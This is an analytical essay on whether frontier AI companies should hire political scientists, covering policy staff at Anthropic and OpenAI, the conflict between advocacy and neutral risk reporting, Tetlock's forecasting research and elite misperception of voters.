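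Anthropic says its Societal Impacts team influences how Claude behaves and how the company designs its products. This is plausible, since the team can see how people use the model, but it is Anthropic's own account. The institute may also have influenced one of the company's public positions. In February, Anthropic left out an offer to pause alongside rivals, and the institute's June essay came close to making that offer. Clark's team might have persuaded Amodei, or Amodei might have changed his mind on his own and let the institute publish the new position.

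Policy staff can also make a company's position worse. Anthropic's employees wrote the leaked draft bill, and Amodei never read it. The bill is the clearest example of policy staff determining what a frontier company asked for, but having specialists write a proposal doesn't help much if the person who answers for it doesn't read it.

OpenAI's policy staff have had most of their visible success outside the company. Curi credits OpenAI with influencing the AI transparency laws in California and New York. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which several large states adopt similar rules and create something close to a national standard without waiting for Congress. This is more flexible than asking the federal government to override the states, and it suits OpenAI nearly as well because the company still gets one set of rules that it helped to write.

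### The advisers who lost

Page Hedley's plan for cooperation at OpenAI met a counter-proposal to play governments against one another, which shows how early this kind of defeat began. Brundage's departure is harder to classify. He said he wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased than an employee can be. He also wrote in his farewell essay that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about the leaders, they agreed with their adviser that the company wasn't ready and still closed his team.

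This is consistent with decoupling, but OpenAI could have had an innocent reason. It moved members of the team to other groups, as a company might if it wanted every department to think about readiness. That explanation would be more likely if those departments then made different decisions.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who studied AI's social effects at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 when the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a guest essay for The New York Times, she warned that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what people confide to a chatbot, but she didn't stop the advertisements. Anthropic then hired her to connect its economic research with how it trains and develops models. A specialist who loses an argument at one company may therefore get another chance at a competitor, which gives companies some reason to listen to the specialists they want to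 keep.

These cases overrepresent conflict. An adviser who talks her chief executive out of a bad idea leaves no trace, because the idea never becomes public and she has no reason to resign. Policy staff have probably prevented more bad ideas from going ahead than anybody can document. But a team that nobody consulted would leave no trace either, so the lack of evidence can't count in the companies' favour.

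### Can an advocate also be a neutral witness?

Companies employ policy staff to report on the dangers of AI and to get laws passed, and success at one can undermine the other. Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that Anthropic is trying to be a neutral authority on AI's effects, an advocate for particular policies and a political outsider in the Trump era, and that it can't be all three for long.

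He cares most about the neutral authority. Many people who worry about AI hope that a small disaster or near miss will persuade governments to act in time. Somebody then has to show that AI was responsible, and often only the developer has the data. Politicians might believe a developer that raises the alarm, because a company normally has good reason not to frighten people about its own product. But once the company is also campaigning for a law, its opponents treat the alarm as part of the campaign. The company may then feel it has to publish something even more alarming to overcome their doubts, which gives them another reason to doubt it.

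Leicht points out that anybody who believed AI was dangerous would expect more information to help the case for regulation, and he doesn't accuse Anthropic of exaggerating. But honest findings can mislead if a company chooses which ones to release. Suppose Anthropic ran ten studies and three had alarming results. If it published only those three, readers would think the danger was greater than the ten studies suggested, even if every word was true. An advocate has a motive to choose findings this way, and outsiders couldn't see the other seven studies.

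Leicht speculated that Anthropic might give money to Public First, a political group that supports AI safety. By September 2026 Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*), more than the $37 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. Some of the group's money supported Alex Bores, the New York legislator, in his race for Congress. He lost to a candidate who benefited from attacks on him by Leading the Future, a group with links to OpenAI. It's hard to imagine a politician whose opponent was backed by Anthropic's money treating the company's next risk report as disinterested.

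Keeping the institute separate from Heck's policy team should help a little. But Jack Clark leads the institute, and his description of Anthropic's strategy helped draw the attacks Leicht discusses. He had talked about making AI systems more transparent and then using what that revealed to ask for further policies. A co-founder with a large stake in the company and a known political strategy is an awkward choice to lead its neutral research, however honest he is.

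Leicht recommends that Anthropic do less politics and protect its reputation as a source. He thinks it would give up little, because its compromise on SB 1047 failed and SB 53 would probably have passed anyway. He may underrate the effect of a company's support. Amodei says the author of SB 53 made concessions to keep a second large company from opposing it, which suggests that legislators care how many large companies oppose a bill. Leicht also concedes that a retreat would bring Anthropic very little credibility in the next few years, since its critics wouldn't believe it had changed. A company that expects the most dangerous period within those years has a fair reason to keep campaigning.

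His argument also assumes that nobody else can do the job. That became less convincing in August 2026, when METR gained access to Anthropic's unreleased models and internal data. An outside evaluator that publishes both reassuring and alarming findings can warn of risks without asking anyone to trust Anthropic's political judgement, but only while Anthropic continues to give it access.

Leicht wrote about Anthropic, but the problem is just as serious at OpenAI. In his election memo, Lehane reports that OpenAI's analysts found probable Chinese influence operations spreading the claim that AI construction raises household electricity bills. The analysts may well be right, but Lehane also uses the memo to warn candidates against restricting data centres, and the finding could lead politicians to dismiss residents who have noticed higher bills. OpenAI would be easier to believe if it gave independent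 researchers the accounts and posts behind the finding, along with any operations it had found promoting the opposite view.

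## Should AI companies hire more political scientists?

If companies misjudge politics, one obvious remedy is to employ people who have studied it. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. The biggest decisions at a frontier AI company depend on political judgements.
2. The people who run these companies make those judgements badly.
3. Political scientists would make them better.
4. Leaders would act on the advice of political scientists who worked for them.

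The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are is about 41 per cent. That might still be enough to justify hiring political scientists, because ten of them at $400,000 a year each, the salary Karpf saw Anthropic offer for entry-level jobs, would cost the company about half an hour's revenue. A bigger worry than the cost is that they would make leaders more confident without making them more accurate.

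The decisions are political. A company thinking of holding back a model has to guess whether its rivals would do the same, and in the invented example that guess could settle the decision. The leaders' record of judging politics is mixed. Curi reports that people in Congress and the White House see them as a growing political liability, but Amodei was right about the fate of SB 1047, so at least one of them can judge politics well when he takes the time.

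### What the advocates ask for

Andrew Hall wants political science to reach AI companies faster. In late 2025 he launched Free Systems, a research lab at Stanford that releases new work every week. In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), he says "we're trying to speak directly to the labs and to governments", and not only to other academics.

One of the lab's studies found that when users with left-of-centre views asked AI models how to vote in Japan, every model recommended the Japanese Communist Party. Japan's major news outlets had blocked AI models from reading their articles, while the party's 100-year-old newspaper had left its archive open. An engineer who knew nothing about the Japanese press might easily have missed this and looked for a left-wing bias in the models instead.

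Richard Ngo, who used to work on AI governance at OpenAI, makes the broader argument that people in AI safety should think much harder about the social and political forces that will shape the next decade or two. In a talk to effective altruists in Boston, he said that AI safety started as a set of ideas, grew by founding organisations, and now affects national and international politics. He argued that a movement can do enormous harm by getting regulation wrong, whereas a start-up that fails only goes bankrupt. His example was environmentalism, which he blamed for blocking nuclear power and so making climate change worse. He told the audience to take such claims at about 80 per cent strength.

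*The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the movement has treated political will as fixed rather than as something it could try to change. The post estimates that the beliefs of about 100 to 1,000 people will determine how much political will there is.

Ngo admires the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, but also the journalist Thomas Friedman and Dominic Cummings, a strategist behind Britain's exit from the European Union, so he isn't asking for political scientists in particular. He praises all three for thinking about deep causes, though he grants that they may have been wrong. But research on forecasting is a reason to be wary of people with one big idea.

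### Twenty years of political forecasts

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing whether political experts could predict events. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) describes a 20-year project with 284 experts who averaged more than 12 years' experience. They included political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Tetlock asked them, for example, whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether war would break out in Korea. They answered questions inside and outside their own fields, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*.

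The experts made about 28,000 predictions, which contained 82,361 probability estimates because a single prediction could include a separate probability for each possible outcome. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone.

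The experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events they were 90 per cent sure of happened only about 70 per cent of the time. This is worse than it sounds. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If it happens 70 per cent of the time, her average score is

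0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

Someone who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent would also score 0.25. The expert would have scored 0.21 if she had said 70 per cent, so her overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what she knew.

The better forecasters differed from the worse in how they thought, not in their politics, qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock called the worse group hedgehogs and the better group foxes. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes used many methods and sources, and were happy to say "maybe". Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the rule of predicting more of the same, though not by much. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

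Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock calculated how much a surprising event should have changed each expert's beliefs. Collins reports that in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 per cent of that amount and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. If a surprise should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80 per cent to 50, a typical fox would have dropped to 62 and a typical hedgehog only to 74.

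A company can't tell from a doctorate whether someone makes cautious forecasts. In January 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) published an essay by Hall that mentions a global pause in AI development "the industry knows will never happen". "Never" is overconfident, though he may be right, since the pauses later that year were short and far from global.

Gardner and Tetlock think that political forecasters stop getting much more accurate once they know as much as an attentive reader of good newspapers. If Amodei is such a reader, a political science professor might be no better than he is at predicting what Congress will do, but sound much more confident.

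### Is prediction the wrong test?

The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, argued that experts are more useful for predicting the effects of a particular policy than for predicting what will happen next. He also thought that hedgehogs might be better at this, because a simple theory keeps them from getting lost in detail. A frontier company's hardest political question is also about the effect of a choice, namely whether its rivals will follow if it holds back.

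Gardner and Tetlock answered that they doubt the idea but think it deserves a test. Such forecasts are hard to score, because an expert whose prediction fails can say that nobody carried out the policy exactly as she meant it. Tetlock's study therefore doesn't settle whether a political scientist would answer the company's question better than its chief executive, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a political scientist would.

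The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has a different solution. He asks experts who wants to influence a decision, what each of those people wants, how much they care, how flexible they are and how much power they have. A model based on game theory, rather than the experts, then makes the prediction. He says that the CIA and academic specialists credit such methods with about 90 per cent accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock want to know whether his model beats a plain average of the same experts' forecasts, since an average often does better than 80 per cent of the people in it. Either way, a company would be unwise to hire one specialist and rely on her forecasts alone.

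Tetlock says that later tournaments, funded by a US intelligence research agency, showed that organisations can find and train good forecasters. A company that wants forecasts should look for people with good forecasting records, whatever they studied.

### Experts who think the public agrees with them

Political specialists can misjudge what voters think. For *The people think what I think* (2024), Furnas and LaPira surveyed 3,743 unelected political elites, such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists, in late 2020 and early 2021. Respondents gave their own views on a set of policies and guessed what share of the public supported each one. Their guesses were off by an average of 13.7 percentage points when compared with a separate survey of 1,098 likely voters, according to Society Today's *Egocentrism in Politics*.

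Most of the errors leaned towards the guesser's own opinion. In an interview with Grossmann, *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), Furnas says that people who strongly favoured a policy overestimated public support for it by about 12 points, and strong opponents underestimated it by about as much. If half of voters backed a new tax, its strong supporters would guess about 62 per cent and its strong opponents about 38. The researchers found the same bias across parties and occupations. Their sample included the heads of companies' government affairs departments, who do the kind of job AI companies are now filling.

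Only 5 per cent of the people contacted for the study replied. But when Baldwin, Becker and colleagues reran the analysis and checked it against a different national survey in *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"* (2024), the results largely held up. The original study doesn't show that specialists understand the public any worse than chief executives do. Furnas guesses that elites do better than ordinary people, "although still pretty bad".

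Working at an AI company could make an adviser's guesses about voters worse. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* cites a Stanford report in which 73 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. An adviser who picked up her colleagues' optimism, and assumed that voters shared even some of it, would underestimate how angry they will become. The company could correct this error by buying a poll, without hiring anyone.

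### What specialists do better

Tetlock himself says that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. AI companies often need these skills more than predictions. The Institute for Security and Technology found the gaps in OpenAI's federal proposal by asking what it would take to make the plan work. It saw that the duties listed in the proposal have to happen in sequence, and that some steps are missing. Finding this required knowing how governments carry out laws, but it didn't require a forecast.

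Small details of procedure can matter just as much. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) describes draft conditions for evaluators that the government would license. Some versions would admit only for-profit organisations, or restrict the hiring of people who had recently left a frontier company. Such rules might exclude METR, a nonprofit. The post relies on accounts from people involved in drafting bills, so the final text may differ considerably. In the post, ethanelasky also complains that AI safety researchers around San Francisco end conversations with "I guess we need more regulation", as though they had no influence over the wording.

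Political scientists can also help shape the models without joining an AI company. According to his profile at the Hoover Institution, where he is a senior fellow, Hall built a test of whether frontier models resist authoritarian requests, and Anthropic used it to train and evaluate Opus 4.8.

Nobody has scored people who design institutions the way Tetlock scored forecasters, so the designers' reputation may also exceed their skill. Their designs depend on predictions too. For example, the outside board that Hall proposed for Anthropic would protect the public only if its members dared to delay a profitable model.

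The companies' known mistakes suggest that a political scientist is often the wrong person to ask. A procurement lawyer could have told OpenAI whether it had the usual right to end its Pentagon contract, and a former congressional aide could have warned Anthropic how the press would portray its draft bill.

| What the company wants to know | Whom to ask | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Will this bill pass? | Several forecasters with good records | Averaging their forecasts cancels some of their errors |
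| What do voters think about data centres? | A pollster | Specialists tend to assume that voters agree with them |
| Can we end a government contract early? | A procurement lawyer | The answer depends on law and the contract's wording |
| What would stop a future chief executive from breaking our promises? | A scholar of institutions | Governments have faced this problem for centuries |

### Paid to disagree

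Hiring political scientists won't help if leaders ignore their advice, and the companies' existing policy teams have won some arguments and lost others. An employee who depends on the chief executive for her salary and shares soon learns which objections he will tolerate. He may also have chosen her because they already agreed.

The economist Robin Hanson, in the same exchange with Gardner and Tetlock, explains why managers might not want accurate advice even when it's cheap. He has tried to sell companies internal betting markets in which employees forecast sales and completion dates. Most companies don't dispute that these forecasts are more accurate, but they aren't interested. A large project needs supporters, and doubts scare them away. If the project fails, a record that respected colleagues had questioned it makes the manager easy to blame.

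Better information may not change a leader's mind anyway. The political scientist Adam Thal, whom Grossmann also interviewed, found that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial struggles, and that correcting the politicians doesn't change their opinions. Keeping those opinions may be reasonable, because a politician can support a policy for reasons unrelated to how much constituents struggle.

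OpenAI's hiring of Dean Ball shows that a company will employ a critic. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), his introduction to his team's blog, carries a notice that posts give only their authors' views. The notice lets him write more freely, but it also means OpenAI doesn't have to act on what he writes.

Hall's own work shows how easily scholars and companies become entangled. He advised Meta for eight years, first on governance and global affairs and later in its wearable devices division. His Stanford University page, *Andrew Hall*, lists him as a current adviser to Meta, but his newer Hoover profile says this work has ended. He still advises the cryptocurrency research team at Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that funds some of the political opposition to AI safety rules. He also published *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* in a series that OpenAI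 paid for, although the institute that runs the series says it kept editorial independence.

These ties have taught him how technology companies work, and they don't make his arguments wrong. But he benefits when companies value political scientists, and readers may reasonably wonder whether he would criticise Meta as freely as he criticises Anthropic.

### Advisers, directors and officials

A company could instead take advice from academics who keep their university jobs and so have less to lose by objecting. But an outside adviser sees only what the company shows her. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) that he couldn't think clearly about frontier companies without being inside one. He is probably right that insiders learn more, though anyone who wanted the job would have a motive to believe that.

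Sending busy decision-makers outsiders' research in simpler language doesn't solve the problem either. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer, 2025), published in Internet Policy Review, examined two attempts to connect researchers with government: the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative and a consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute. It concluded that research reaches policy through relationships between academics, officials and practitioners, and that simplifying the research isn't enough. Two cases are a small basis for a general rule, and three of the four authors work at Data & Society, the research institute that set up the collaborative. Relying on relationships also creates a dilemma for AI companies, because the adviser a chief executive knows and trusts is often the one who finds it hardest to oppose him.

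Directors have more power than advisers because they can vote and dismiss the chief executive, but that may not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose members included the policy researcher Helen Toner, fired Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to quit, he returned within five days, and Toner left the board. Anthropic's trust could still put a political scientist on the board without Amodei's approval, but besides her vote, she would need allies among the staff and investors before a crisis began.

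Specialists in government can help write rules that bind every company. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised its members on new technology until 1995. Oduro and Kneese (2024), in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, argue that government also needs people from the humanities and social sciences, because the harm an AI system does depends partly on who uses it and where. Public employment doesn't guarantee independence, though, since the Office of Technology Assessment was closed when a new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich no longer wanted it.

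Companies and governments also compete for the same few people. Axios notes that Ball was a senior policy adviser at the White House before he joined OpenAI. Curi reports that OpenAI expanded its policy team just as efforts to regulate AI intensified across the country, which is when governments most need such people. If a company hires an official who would have written a better law, its decisions may improve while the rules for the whole industry get worse.

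### What a useful job would include

A political specialist inside a company would need to see major plans before the leaders decide. Changing a draft bill is easy until a newspaper prints it, after which any change is a public retreat. Once the company has announced a decision, she also has to defend it, and she may persuade herself that it was right, like the debaters who prepared only one side. Seeing plans early would also give her regular contact with the people who decide, and so a chance to build the relationships that Meyer and the other authors consider essential.

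She would also need the right to put her disagreement in writing and send it to the board. Otherwise a chief executive who ignored her could later say that nobody had warned him. A written record would also let outsiders tell whether the specialist had been overruled or never consulted. Company lawyers would probably object, because shareholders could use the record in court. One solution would be to keep the record private but let the outside evaluators read it.

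The right would mean little if the chief executive could fire her for using it. Ball opened his team's blog with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" can restrain people who want power. Madison proposed giving rival officials the means and motive to resist one another. In a company, this could mean letting only the board dismiss her.

Finally, the company should record and score her forecasts, because otherwise it can't tell whether she knows more than the executives or only sounds surer. It would need a lot of forecasts. Suppose she gives ten unrelated events a 90 per cent chance each, but events she rates that likely happen only 70 per cent of the time, as with Tetlock's experts. There is still about a 15 per cent chance that at least nine of the ten will happen, which would make her look reliable. With 100 such events, the chance that at least 90 will happen is less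 than one in 100,000.

The executives should answer the same questions as the political scientist, since hiring her for her forecasts makes sense only if she forecasts better than they do. Most of the questions should have answers within months, such as whether a bill will leave committee by March. If the company never holds back, it can't score her estimate of whether rivals would follow. But she and Amodei could each write down the chance that OpenAI will match Anthropic's 14-day wait by next summer, and then see whose forecast was better.
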